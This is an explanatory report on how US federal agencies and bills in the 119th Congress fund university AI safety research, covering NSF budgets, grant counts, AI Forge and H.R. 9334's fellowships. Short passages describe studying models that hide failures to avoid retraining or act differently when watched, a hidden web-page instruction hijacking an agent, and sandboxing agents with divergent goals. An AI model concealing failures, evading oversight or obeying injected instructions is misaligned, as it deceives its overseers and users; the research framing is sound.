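# US bills to fund AI safety research through universities and federal science agencies

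## What is AI safety research, and how does federal science money reach a university?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that act against the intentions of their developers or users. In the United States, AI companies do much of this research and universities do some. The federal government is the largest outside source of money for universities' scientific research in general. Several bills in the 119th Congress (January 2025 to 3 January 2027) would pay for AI research, training and computing at universities, mostly through the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research there. Few of those bills name safety as their purpose. Whether they would lead to more safety research depends partly on what counts as safety research and partly on how money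 gets from Congress to a laboratory.

### Three projects, and a neighbouring field

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, stores what it learns from text as billions of numbers. Nobody can read those numbers as a list of rules, so researchers in interpretability try to work out what they do. In a typical project, a team records the activity inside a model while it processes thousands of true and false statements, and looks for a pattern that separates the two. The team then alters that pattern and checks whether the model's answers change. This last step tests whether the pattern helps produce the answers or only accompanies them.

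Other researchers test for deceptive behaviour. They might give a model a task it cannot complete honestly, tell it that failure will lead to retraining, and see whether it reports the failure. They run the task twice, once with signs that someone is checking the work and once without. A model that is merely bad at the task should do about equally badly both times, so a gap between the runs is a reason to suspect something other than incompetence.

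A robustness project starts with a way to attack an AI system. For example, someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page follows it instead of the user's instructions. The researchers collect such attacks, change the system to resist them, and invite new attackers to test it. They report how many attacks still succeed and how much less useful the defence makes the system for ordinary tasks.

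All three projects study the AI system itself. Much of what governments call AI research instead applies AI to other sciences, as when a biologist uses a model to predict the shape of a protein or an astronomer uses one to sort telescope images. Making AI more useful for this work does not necessarily make it safer. The two fields overlap in places, since a chemist who lets an AI system run laboratory equipment has good reason to care about robustness, but funding for AI applied to science is not funding for AI safety research.

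Federal documents often list AI safety research alongside other AI research. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes interpretability, control and robustness among the AI topics the agency intends to support. It also directs new investment in NSF's AI research institutes towards AI for science and the overlap of AI with quantum technology. In 2026 NSF also announced regional computing hubs to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A rise in the federal AI research budget is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of a rise in funding for safety research.

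US law rarely uses the phrase "AI safety research". The usual term is "trustworthy AI", which covers privacy and fairness as well as safety and security.

### The agencies

The National Science Foundation (NSF), founded in 1950, makes most of its awards to universities. Congress gave it $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page says the agency invests over $700 million a year in AI. An executive order of September 2026 directed the change of name from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", so recent NSF documents may use either term for the same programmes.

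The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards. Safety bills usually direct it to develop tests and guidance, though it can also fund outside researchers. The NIST office that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is part of the Defense Department. Its programme managers set a technical goal, choose teams from universities and companies to pursue it, and can end the work if a team misses its milestones. The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers, and also makes grants to universities.

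### From a law to a student's stipend

A federal research programme normally involves two kinds of law. An authorization creates the programme or sets the most that Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. An authorization gives an agency no money to spend, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* for the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. Congress may later fund the programme in full, in part or not at all, even if the authorization calls for "not less than" a certain sum.

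Different committees write the two laws. In the House, a bill to create an NSF programme goes to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees handle the funding, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process* explains, and they are not bound by the Science Committee's support for a programme. If Congress hasn't finished the funding bills by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary measure that in most cases keeps agencies' funding near the previous year's level.

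Congress can appropriate far less than it has authorized. For fiscal year 2026, the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, authorized $17.8 billion for NSF. According to NSF, Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, or 49 per cent of that. The President had asked for $3.9 billion, but neither the request nor the authorization bound Congress. Congress can also keep funding a programme after its authorization has expired, because the separation between authorization and appropriation rests on House and Senate rules, not the Constitution. According to Saturno, it has done so repeatedly.

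Most of NSF's money comes in one large account for research. A new programme without its own appropriation can draw on that account, but it then competes with everything else NSF pays for. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency, partly blames its decline on "authorization bills that loaded the agency with obligations and never sent the money".

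If the money does come, NSF publishes a call for proposals. In August 2026, for example, it released 12 calls worth over $1.5 billion in total. Some calls let applicants choose the subject, while others name a goal, as a call for work on deceptive AI would. For calls that name a goal, NSF's acting head, Brian Stone, promises to "specify the objective, never the method" (Stone, 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*).

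A professor who wants to run the deception tests described above writes a proposal, and the university submits it. The proposal then goes through merit review, in which outside experts rate proposals and agency staff choose among them. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, a programme officer (the NSF employee in charge of a research area) checks that the proposal is complete and typically finds at least three outside experts to read it. The experts judge its intellectual merit (what it could add to knowledge) and its broader impacts (what it could do for society). Besides these ratings, NSF can weigh the balance of its portfolio, the chance of an unusually large advance, or the special aims of a programme. The programme officer then advises a division director to fund or decline the proposal, as NSF's *Merit Review Process* describes, and NSF tries to give an answer within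 six months.

In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed adding another step by giving political appointees approval power over grants across the government. In November, van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF had backed away from its plan to align its own process with the proposal.

NSF estimates that it received 32,200 proposals for research grants in fiscal year 2025 and funded 5,800 of them, or 18 per cent. The median grant was $154,200 a year, and grants lasted three years on average. The university receives the money and keeps a share for buildings and administration, at a rate it negotiates with the government. The professor spends the rest, mostly on people. The main cost is often a graduate research assistant, who receives tuition and a monthly stipend and runs many of the experiments.

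Grants for individual projects are modest. NSF's graduate fellowships, a separate programme, cost $53,000 a year per student. At that rate, one student would use about a third of the median grant before the university took its share. Across all fields, NSF money supported an estimated 40,200 graduate students in 2025, about 4 per cent of those in US science and engineering.

### What a bill can pay for

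A grant to a professor is only one of the instruments open to Congress. The main ones are these:

- A project grant pays a professor or a small team to carry out one proposed study.
- A research assistantship pays a graduate student's stipend and tuition out of a professor's grant, in return for work on that grant.
- A fellowship pays for a student or young researcher whom the funder has picked as a person, whichever professor they work with.
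- A centre award pays a group of researchers, often at several universities, to work on a shared theme for five years or so.
- A scholarship for service pays for a student's education, and the student repays it by working for the government for a set time.
- A prize pays whoever reaches a stated goal, and normally pays nothing for failed attempts.
- An award of computing time gives researchers the use of powerful machines in place of cash.

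A grant and an assistantship usually come together, since the grant funds the assistantship. The professor largely decides the student's topic, while the call for proposals and the reviewers largely determine the professor's. A fellowship gives the student more freedom. NSF's best-known fellowship for students, the Graduate Research Fellowship, provides a $37,000 stipend and $16,000 for the university in each of three years. At the University of Illinois Chicago, the university manages the funds and pays the student $3,083 a month, according to its student guide, *NSF Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP)*. NSF offered 2,500 of these fellowships for the 2026–27 academic year, from nearly 14,000 applicants. It expects to offer about 1,500 under its current call.

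Several of the other instruments also have existing programmes to build on. CyberCorps, an NSF scholarship-for-service programme, trains cybersecurity staff for the government. NSF planned to spend $72 million on it in 2025 and has asked for $22 million for 2027. For computing time, NSF has run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data and tools, as a pilot since 2024. A bill that extends one of these programmes can use its existing staff and rules instead of waiting for NSF to write rules for a new one.

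### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

Several of the current bills would amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The act (U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2020) sets up a government-wide effort with four purposes: to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, ensure US leadership in AI research, prepare the workforce for AI, and coordinate civilian, defence and intelligence agencies.

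Section 5401 of the original Act, which covers NSF, matters most for universities. It requires NSF to fund AI research and education, and authorized $868 million for that in fiscal year 2021, rising to $1.06 billion in 2025, or about $4.8 billion over the five years. A single clause covers both research that contributes to trustworthy AI and research that applies AI to scientific discovery. It sets no share for either, so NSF could satisfy the clause by funding mostly the second kind.

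The section on the Department of Energy is more specific. It authorized about $1.15 billion over the same years and listed seven research topics, one of which includes "safety and robustness, including assurance, verification, validation, security, and control". Again, it specified no amount for this research.

The Act also wrote the AI research institutes into law. These centres receive initial awards of five years, which an agency can renew for five more after another merit review, and "trustworthiness" is one of the themes they may take. The Act created the task force that planned the NAIRR. It also provided for a five-year trial of fast grants for "rapidly evolving, high priority topics", starting with AI, with short applications and review inside NSF. The Act authorizes money for NSF and the Energy Department's main AI programme only through fiscal year 2025, and the Initiative itself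 ends on 1 January 2031.

An amendment to this Act can be short. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Workforce for AI Trust Act* (2024), a bill from the previous Congress, would have added fellowships in trustworthy AI to section 5401. It would also have required NSF to encourage the use of AI to speed up discovery in every field it supports, so provisions on safety and AI for science again appeared within a few paragraphs of each other.

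### How a bill becomes law, or lapses

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, and Frank Lucas, a Republican, introduced that bill in July 2024, and the House referred it to the science committee. A committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a markup, a meeting where members can amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber, or "floor". The House can pass a bill by a simple majority, though leaders often put uncontroversial bills through a faster procedure that needs two-thirds. In the Senate, one member's objection can slow a bill down, and ending debate normally takes 60 of 100 votes. The other chamber must then pass the same text before the President can sign or veto it. Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can override a veto.

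A bill that has not completed this process when a two-year Congress ends expires, however far it got. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning. The Workforce for AI Trust Act expired in January 2025, and bills still pending in the 119th Congress will expire on 3 January 2027.

Small science bills seldom get their own floor time, and their sponsors often try to attach them to a larger bill that Congress feels it must pass. The 2020 Act began in March of that year as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), and Congress later put a version of it into the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the $740 billion package. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the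 National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The AI provisions became law on January 1, 2021, two days before that Congress ended.

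## How much AI safety research does the government already fund at universities?

NSF publishes a yearly total for AI funding but does not report AI safety research separately. The most detailed outside count suggests that research mainly about the robustness, safety or interpretability of AI systems received about 8 per cent of the AI funding in NSF's computer science directorate between 2018 and 2022. At 2024 spending levels, that would be roughly $27 million a year. NSF also ran one small programme specifically on AI safety, which no longer takes proposals. In 2026, NSF and DARPA started another, AI Forge.

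### What NSF counts as AI

The "over $700 million" a year that NSF advertises covers much more than the study of AI systems. VCU's web page *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a list that NSF used before it recently changed its terminology. The list has six headings: new AI methods, applications of AI, access to research resources, trustworthy and ethical AI, education, and partnerships. It doesn't include an amount for any of them. In 2025 Tess deBlanc-Knowles, NSF's special assistant for AI, described the same money at an event run by The Learning Agency, an education organisation. She used four headings (research, translation into practical results, infrastructure and workforce), none of which was trustworthy AI.

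*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2026, lists $636 million in AI spending by the agency for 2024. Just over half, $342 million, went to the computer science directorate, which funds most of NSF's research on AI systems themselves. Engineering received $78 million, mathematics and the physical sciences $73 million, and the directorate for technology and partnerships $72 million, with smaller sums for education, biology and the social sciences. Much of the total therefore went to fields where researchers are more likely to use AI than to study it.

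The President's 2026 budget request would have shifted the balance further in that direction. It would have cut AI spending in computer science to $285 million, while raising it from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences.

NSF reports $965 million in AI funding for 2025, about 50 per cent more than in 2024, although its overall budget shrank slightly. The increase may include both new research and existing work that NSF had started to count as AI, and the budget tables do not separate the two. According to a footnote, the AI figure may also overlap with other topics and programmes, so the same grant could appear under biotechnology, for example. *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026), published by the commercial grants website Granted AI, lists only $494 million in "core" AI funding from NSF for the same year, presumably because it uses a narrower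 definition. The President has requested $655 million for AI at NSF for 2027.

Other agencies' figures are no easier to use. SCSP (2024), a think tank on technology and national security, tried to add up five years of federal spending on AI research but found no standard, timely or accurate reporting. Continuing resolutions also made it harder to track programmes from year to year. Finding out how much goes to safety therefore requires looking at individual grants.

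### A count of 500 grants

*Trust Issues*, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, examined AI grants from NSF's computer science directorate. The researchers searched NSF's public database for grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 that matched terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 grants for each year, many of which had little to do with AI. The researchers drew 100 at random from each year, removed the irrelevant ones and classified the rest based on their titles and abstracts.

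A project to raise a model's score on a computer vision test counted as "capabilities", and one that used machine learning to study rainfall counted as an application. Trustworthy AI consisted of four other categories: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy.

About 6 per cent of the AI money went to grants whose main subject was robustness or safety, and about 2 per cent each to interpretability and fairness. Privacy research grew from under 1 per cent in 2018 to around 5 or 6 per cent in 2022. Together, the four subjects received between 10 and 15 per cent a year, with no clear trend. Including grants that covered one of these subjects only secondarily raises the share over the whole period to 18 per cent.

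The dollar figures in the table are those shares of the $342 million the directorate planned to spend on AI in 2024. They are rough, since the shares may have changed after 2022.

| What counts | Share of AI money, 2018–22 | At 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability as the main subject | 2% | $7 million |
| Robustness or safety as the main subject | 6% | $21 million |
| Either of these | 8% | $27 million |
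| Any trustworthy AI topic as the main subject | 10–15% | $34–51 million |
| Any trustworthy AI topic, even as a side interest | 18% | $62 million |

NSF's average research grant is $192,400 a year, so $27 million would fund about 140 projects at once. That is a real field of research, but a small one compared with the rest of NSF's AI work. The $27 million is about 4 per cent of the agency's total AI funding for 2024, assuming the other directorates funded no safety research.

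The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. It held at most 100 AI grants a year, so a 2 per cent share for interpretability probably means one or two grants, and a doubling of the field could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also sorted the grants by judging short abstracts, and they point out that a full proposal may contain safety work that the abstract leaves out. They could also have counted too much as safety work, since an applicant can easily mention robustness without planning to study it.

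A larger problem is that the study defined "robustness and safety" broadly. Its example is a project that helps a vision system learn reliable patterns instead of accidental ones. Such work makes AI more dependable, but someone mainly worried about a model deceiving its developers would count little of it. Funding for research on deception or loss of human control was probably well below $27 million in these years, but the study has no separate category for it, so it can't show how far below.

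Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that less than 1 per cent of the money going into AI development addressed its security weaknesses (Strout, 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). This is much lower than the 6 per cent, but it doesn't contradict that figure because he was talking only about security, and apparently about AI spending in general.

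The Federation also estimated that NSF programmes devoted to some aspect of trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, compared with nearly $800 million for all of NSF's AI research. If both of its estimates are roughly right, much of the trustworthy AI research at universities was funded through general calls for proposals, in which professors chose their own subjects.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

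Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the closest NSF has come to a dedicated AI safety programme. NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Two linked philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, to be passed on to researchers. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, an entry in a database of government funding, gives a planned budget of $20 million, so private money would have covered about a quarter.

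A "learning-enabled system" is anything that learns from data, such as a chatbot or a robot. NSF wanted research that would ensure the safety of such systems "with high levels of confidence". Research that only improved accuracy or efficiency would not be enough. The systems had to withstand extreme events and allow monitoring for unusual and unsafe behaviour.

NSF says the first round of awards totaled $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, one project set out to develop learning algorithms that take safety into account. Two others worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. One of these used a variant that tracks the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average, which helps when a rare outcome is a disaster.

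*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reports that researchers at the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, took part in two of the programme's first projects. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas lead one, which studies how to connect a system's design before use with how it adapts during use. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists another project in the programme, which combines two styles of machine learning to improve safety. A further award from the partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy provides up to $400,000 to test self-driving methods on small model vehicles. It runs until the end of July 2027, according to GrantEngine, a grants database.

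Most of these topics come from robotics and control engineering, where safety usually means keeping a machine within known limits. This work is useful, and some of the mathematics may apply to other AI systems, but it is quite different from testing whether a language model hides its failures. The call's wording allowed for both kinds of work, and roboticists could easily recognise their own field in the phrase "learning-enabled systems".

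NSF has archived the call and the programme's page, and the last deadline passed almost three years ago. Existing projects still have money, but a professor with a new idea can no longer apply. The usual alternative is to apply to a general AI call and compete with proposals on every other AI topic.

### The AI institutes, and money from elsewhere

NSF's AI research institutes receive far larger awards. Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new national AI research institutes* reports that NSF and its partners announced $140 million for seven new institutes in 2023, or about $20 million each. Their themes included trustworthy AI, cybersecurity, climate change and the study of the brain. One of the seven, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), works exclusively on trustworthy AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

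TRAILS gives a good idea of how broad the term can be. In September 2024 it made five small grants worth $685,000 in total, which UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024), from a University of Maryland computing institute, describes. The grants were for these projects:

- improving AI-generated health information
- making self-driving vehicles safer and more trusted
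- addressing differences in education by race and location
- studying AI-generated social media posts during a pandemic or natural disaster
- building frameworks for the use of language models in academia

Only the project on vehicles is plainly about the safety of an AI system. The others may well deserve funding, but a law that paid for "trustworthy AI" could produce a similar list without supporting any research on interpretability or deception.

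The next large round of funding was less focused on AI safety. In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub. It listed the institutes' fields as mental health, materials discovery, education, human-AI collaboration and drug development. None of the five has safety as its theme, though some of their work will touch on it, particularly in mental health, where a bad answer from a chatbot can do harm.

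Other agencies pay for individual projects. In August 2026, the University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) announced Energy Department funding for research on protecting the AI that detects faults in the electric grid. Such research is classed as AI security and may not appear in lists of AI safety grants. The same is true of NSF's new CyberAI scholarships, which train some students to build AI systems that withstand attack.

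Companies also fund university safety research, sometimes by supporting a single student. Mace AI, for example, is paying for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia who works on interpretability and safety, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026). Much larger sums go to making AI useful for science. NSF put $75 million and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million into a project to build open AI models for researchers, led by the Allen Institute for AI. Interpretability researchers can benefit from open models because they need access to the numbers inside, but the project's stated aim is to speed up science. NSF's contribution to it is nearly four times the planned budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

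### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that DARPA lead a programme with NSF and CAISI "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". This was one of roughly 125 to 150 actions in the Plan, by Curl's count, and a related action was to coordinate an AI hackathon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed a call for "major investment" in the three subjects, but the recommendation did not name a sum.

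NSF responded quickly to other parts of the Plan. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* promised a series of initiatives within weeks, starting with new AI institutes. AI Forge, the programme on interpretability, control and robustness, took longer. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In June, DARPA and NSF published a research agenda and asked universities for information.

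DARPA's agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), includes research that fits even a narrow definition of AI safety. It calls for ways to identify which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, as in the interpretability project described in the previous section, and for tests that still predict an AI agent's behaviour when the agent has detected that it is being tested. It also calls for secure "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what an agent can do, on the assumption that the agent's goals may differ from its operator's. Checking every action beforehand would slow the agent down too much, so the agenda suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the rest afterwards or by sampling.

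DARPA argues that these problems need public money because they have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them. That is only partly convincing, since the leading companies do a good deal of interpretability and control research themselves. The argument is stronger for military needs, such as an agent that must handle data at several levels of secrecy without leaking any of it. DARPA also wants methods that correct a misbehaving agent without disrupting fast-moving military missions, whereas a civilian safety researcher might be content to switch the agent off. One of the agenda's interpretability challenges is about judging AI systems that make scientific discoveries, so this agenda, too, includes some AI for science.

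Universities showed strong interest, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the forum through which universities apply, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, sets out the rules. A university may submit only one five-page proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so competing groups at a large university have to settle on a single bid. A governing council picks some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Other foreign researchers can join with approval.

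Each project lasts 12 months, about a third as long as the average NSF grant. DARPA had mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, but the first cycle set a limit of $1.5 million, including overhead. Projects also receive cloud computing and access to AI models, which matters a great deal because experiments in this field can cost more than salaries. The funding is generous for a single year but less suited to doctoral students, who need support for several years and may have to find another source after the first.

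DARPA expects to make several AI Forge awards in each cycle, with a new call about every six months. Ten awards of the maximum size would cost $15 million, more than the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If AI Forge keeps to that schedule, it could soon be the largest federal programme for AI safety research at universities. It could also roughly double the $27 million estimate, but only if the winning projects are about safety and the money does not come out of NSF's existing grants.

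So far it has 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, according to GovSignals. The agenda for the second cycle is already out. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which means building evidence that a system deserves continued trust. It also adds a challenge on controlling AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. The organisers promised to publish the next timetable on 23 October.

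## Which bills would train AI safety researchers?

AI Forge funds one-year projects, but a doctorate takes several years. Two bills in the 119th Congress could support students for longer. The Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) would let NSF offer three-year fellowships for research on trustworthy AI, including safety. The NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) would let NSF fund up to five years of study in AI generally, but it doesn't mention safety. Neither bill would reserve money for safety research. The House science committee approved both on 25 June 2026.

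### The fellowships in H.R. 9334

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, sponsors H.R. 9334. She named Frank Lucas as a cosponsor in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), so the bill has the same two backers as the version that expired in January 2025. At the markup, the committee adopted a substitute that replaces the bill's entire text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9334* (2026) would amend section 5401 of the National AI Initiative Act, the section on NSF.

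Section 5401 already provides for AI fellowships, but only for professors. The U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence research and education* requires NSF to run a programme that helps universities recruit AI faculty and can pay their salaries for up to three years. Another programme gives social scientists, ethicists and lawyers up to a year's salary to start projects in technology ethics. H.R. 9334 would add graduate students and postdoctoral researchers ("postdocs"), who have a doctorate and usually hold a temporary research job.

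A graduate fellowship could cover tuition, fees and a stipend for up to three academic years, the same length as NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship. A postdoc could receive a salary, benefits, moving costs, conference travel and research expenses, also for up to three years. The list for graduate students omits research expenses, so a doctoral student who needed to rent computers for experiments on a large language model would have to use a professor's grant, unless NSF agreed to cover the cost under a clause that allows "other expenses".

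Under the bill, NSF "may support" these fellowships, so it could offer none and still comply. The wording is firmer for the existing programmes for professors, which NSF "shall establish". H.R. 9334 also doesn't specify an amount of funding or a number of fellows. At $53,000 a year per student, the cost of a Graduate Research Fellowship, every $10 million in annual funding would support nearly 190 students at a time.

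### Who could hold one, and for what work

Fellows would have to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Graduate students would have to be studying at least half-time in a programme that NSF accepts. Postdocs would need an appointment at a host institution and a doctorate earned within the five years before the fellowship starts.

The fellowships are open to every discipline, including the social sciences and humanities. This makes sense for some safety research. In the deception tests described earlier, for example, the team has to decide what counts as a lie and how to tell a lie from an honest mistake. A psychologist or philosopher may have more practice with such questions than a computer scientist.

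Each fellow must also "demonstrate a commitment to a career in research" in fields that contribute to trustworthy AI. The bill gives security, safety and reliability as examples and accepts any other aspect of trustworthiness that NIST has established. The word "safety" appears nowhere else in the substitute. A student working on fairness or privacy could probably qualify as easily as one working on deceptive models.

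The bill doesn't explain how a student would demonstrate the commitment. A statement of career plans might be enough, or NSF might want to see earlier work in the field. The commitment would also be hard to enforce, because a fellow who later took a job making chatbots run faster would owe the government nothing, unlike a student on a scholarship for service. The phrase "a career in research" could also exclude some useful people, such as a student who wants to inspect AI systems for a regulator.

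Universities would apply for the money, whereas NSF picks its Graduate Research Fellows individually. An application must describe at least three things:

- how the research is designed to contribute to trustworthy AI, including ways to design, train, evaluate and understand AI systems
- how the fellows will work with the university's AI researchers as members of an interdisciplinary team
- how the university will share findings, good practices or technical solutions with other AI researchers

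The team requirement is probably the most useful of these. It would prevent a philosopher, for example, from spending three years writing about AI without working with the people who build or test it. It may also favour universities that already have strong AI groups, because a college without AI researchers has no team for a fellow to join.

The description of the research is less restrictive. An interpretability project like the one described earlier clearly helps people "understand" AI systems. But a group building software to read medical scans could also argue that better accuracy makes its system more reliable, and reliability is on the list. Whether NSF accepted that argument would depend on its call for proposals and its reviewers.

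Fellowships could include temporary AI-related jobs at federal and state agencies, national laboratories, companies, universities, NIST and other organisations that NSF considers appropriate. A few months at CAISI or an AI company could be very valuable for a safety researcher, since both may have access to models and test results that universities lack. But the jobs don't have to relate to safety, so a fellow could spend the placement helping a company launch a product.

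### Training scientists to use AI

A separate part of H.R. 9334, headed "artificial intelligence skills-based training", would do little for safety. It concerns using AI to speed up discovery in every field of science and engineering that NSF supports. NSF would pay for workshops on new uses of AI in research and for training for students and postdocs. It could also add money to existing grants so that students and postdocs on those grants can learn to apply AI to their own projects. A chemistry student might use the extra money to learn how to predict with AI which molecules are worth making.

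The bill's wording on AI in science is stronger than its wording on the fellowships. NSF "shall seek to encourage" the use of AI in science, while it "may" support research on trustworthy AI. The duty is vague, but NSF could meet much of it cheaply through existing courses and grants. If Congress passed the bill without new money, NSF would have a legal reason to expand its training in AI for science but not to start the fellowships.

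Another provision of the bill, closer to the subject of the fellowships, would let NSF pay universities to hold workshops where researchers from several disciplines work on trustworthy AI systems. This is also optional. A workshop might help a psychologist and a computer scientist plan a joint project, but they would need other funding to carry it out. A further provision would add ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, where practicable, to the panels that review AI proposals.

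### A catalogue of AI jobs

The last section of H.R. 9334 would have NIST develop an "AI workforce framework", a catalogue of the work people do with AI and the tasks, knowledge and skills each kind of work requires. It would have to fit with similar catalogues, including one that NIST maintains for cybersecurity. An entry for someone who tests AI models might list the ability to design an experiment, write software and recognise when a model was trained on the test questions.

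The catalogue could affect what universities teach. NIST would have to promote it to AI programmes at all levels of education. NIST would also use it to help NSF decide which universities qualify for a federal AI scholarship-for-service programme, and to help the government's personnel office describe AI jobs. If the catalogue listed safety testing as a distinct occupation, universities would have a clearer idea of what to teach and government agencies would know whom to look for.

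Separately from the catalogue, the bill would have NIST support education for careers that involve managing AI risks, including testing and evaluation. The catalogue covers all AI work, so safety could be a small part of it. NIST would have to publish the catalogue within a year of developing it, but the bill sets no deadline for developing it.

### The two research amendments

The committee made two additions to H.R. 9334 at the markup. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, offered one of them. Under her text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), NIST "may support" awards to universities and nonprofit research organisations for independent work on measuring AI risks. Researchers could, for example, test AI systems "in realistic environments with actual users" or help NIST develop testing methods and ways to reduce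 risks.

This part of the bill is probably the most useful for safety research because it would fund the research itself. A university could use an award to build the deception tests described earlier. It could also give an AI agent to a group of office workers for a month and record how often it exceeded its instructions, which a short laboratory test might miss. Independent testing matters because an AI company has an interest in how its own tests turn out.

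Still, the amendment permits NIST to act but doesn't require it to, and it provides no money. It also doesn't require AI companies to give the researchers access to anything. The researchers could test products on the market but would need a company's cooperation to study an unreleased model or the internals of a closed one.

Emilia Sykes, a Democrat from Ohio, offered the other amendment, which the U.S. House of Representatives published under the same title. It adds AI's effects on "the workforce and economy" to the research that NSF must support under section 5401. *Rep. Sykes Secures Adoption of Workforce Amendment* (Office of Rep. Emilia Sykes, 2026) links the change to Akron, a former centre of the rubber industry in her district. Sykes also wants research on companies that use AI and personal data to charge each customer the most they will pay.

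These are reasonable subjects for public research, but they are not AI safety research. The amendment could slightly increase competition for money, because it would add economic research to the same clause as trustworthy AI and AI for science, with no minimum amount for any of them.

### How the bill has changed since 2024

The 2024 version, H.R. 9215, was more about ethics. In the House's published text, the fellowships were for bringing "ethical and responsible practices and principles" into AI. Fellows had to show a commitment to a career in "technology ethics, including trustworthy artificial intelligence". The word "safe" appeared in the bill's official description, but none of its provisions mentioned safety.

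The 2026 wording is better for technical safety research. Someone who studies the inner workings of language models could have applied under the 2024 bill, but only by presenting the work as a form of technology ethics. The 2026 text names safety and security, and it makes research the expected career, while the earlier wording might have suited someone who planned to advise a company or write policy.

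Other changes matter too:

| Provision | 2024 version (H.R. 9215) | 2026 substitute (H.R. 9334) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the fellowships | Ethical and responsible practices in AI | Trustworthy AI |
| Career commitment | Technology ethics, including trustworthy AI | Research that contributes to trustworthy AI, with safety as an example |
| Who applies to NSF | The would-be fellow | The university |
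| Recruitment | NSF must reach out to all regions, diverse institutions and under-represented groups | No such duty |
| Workshops on trustworthy AI | Bring social science, ethics and linguistics into the use and evaluation of AI | Build teams from several disciplines to develop trustworthy AI |
| NIST's description of jobs | Jobs in AI risk management | All AI work |

The duty to recruit widely seems to have been cut late, or at least untidily. The fellowship clauses in the 2026 substitute skip from (iv) to (vi), and clause (v) in the 2024 bill contained that duty. NSF could still choose to recruit widely.

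The change to NIST's role is a loss for safety in one respect. Under the 2024 bill, NIST would have described only jobs in managing AI risk, such as testing and evaluation. The new catalogue is far more detailed, but it would cover those jobs along with every other kind of AI work.

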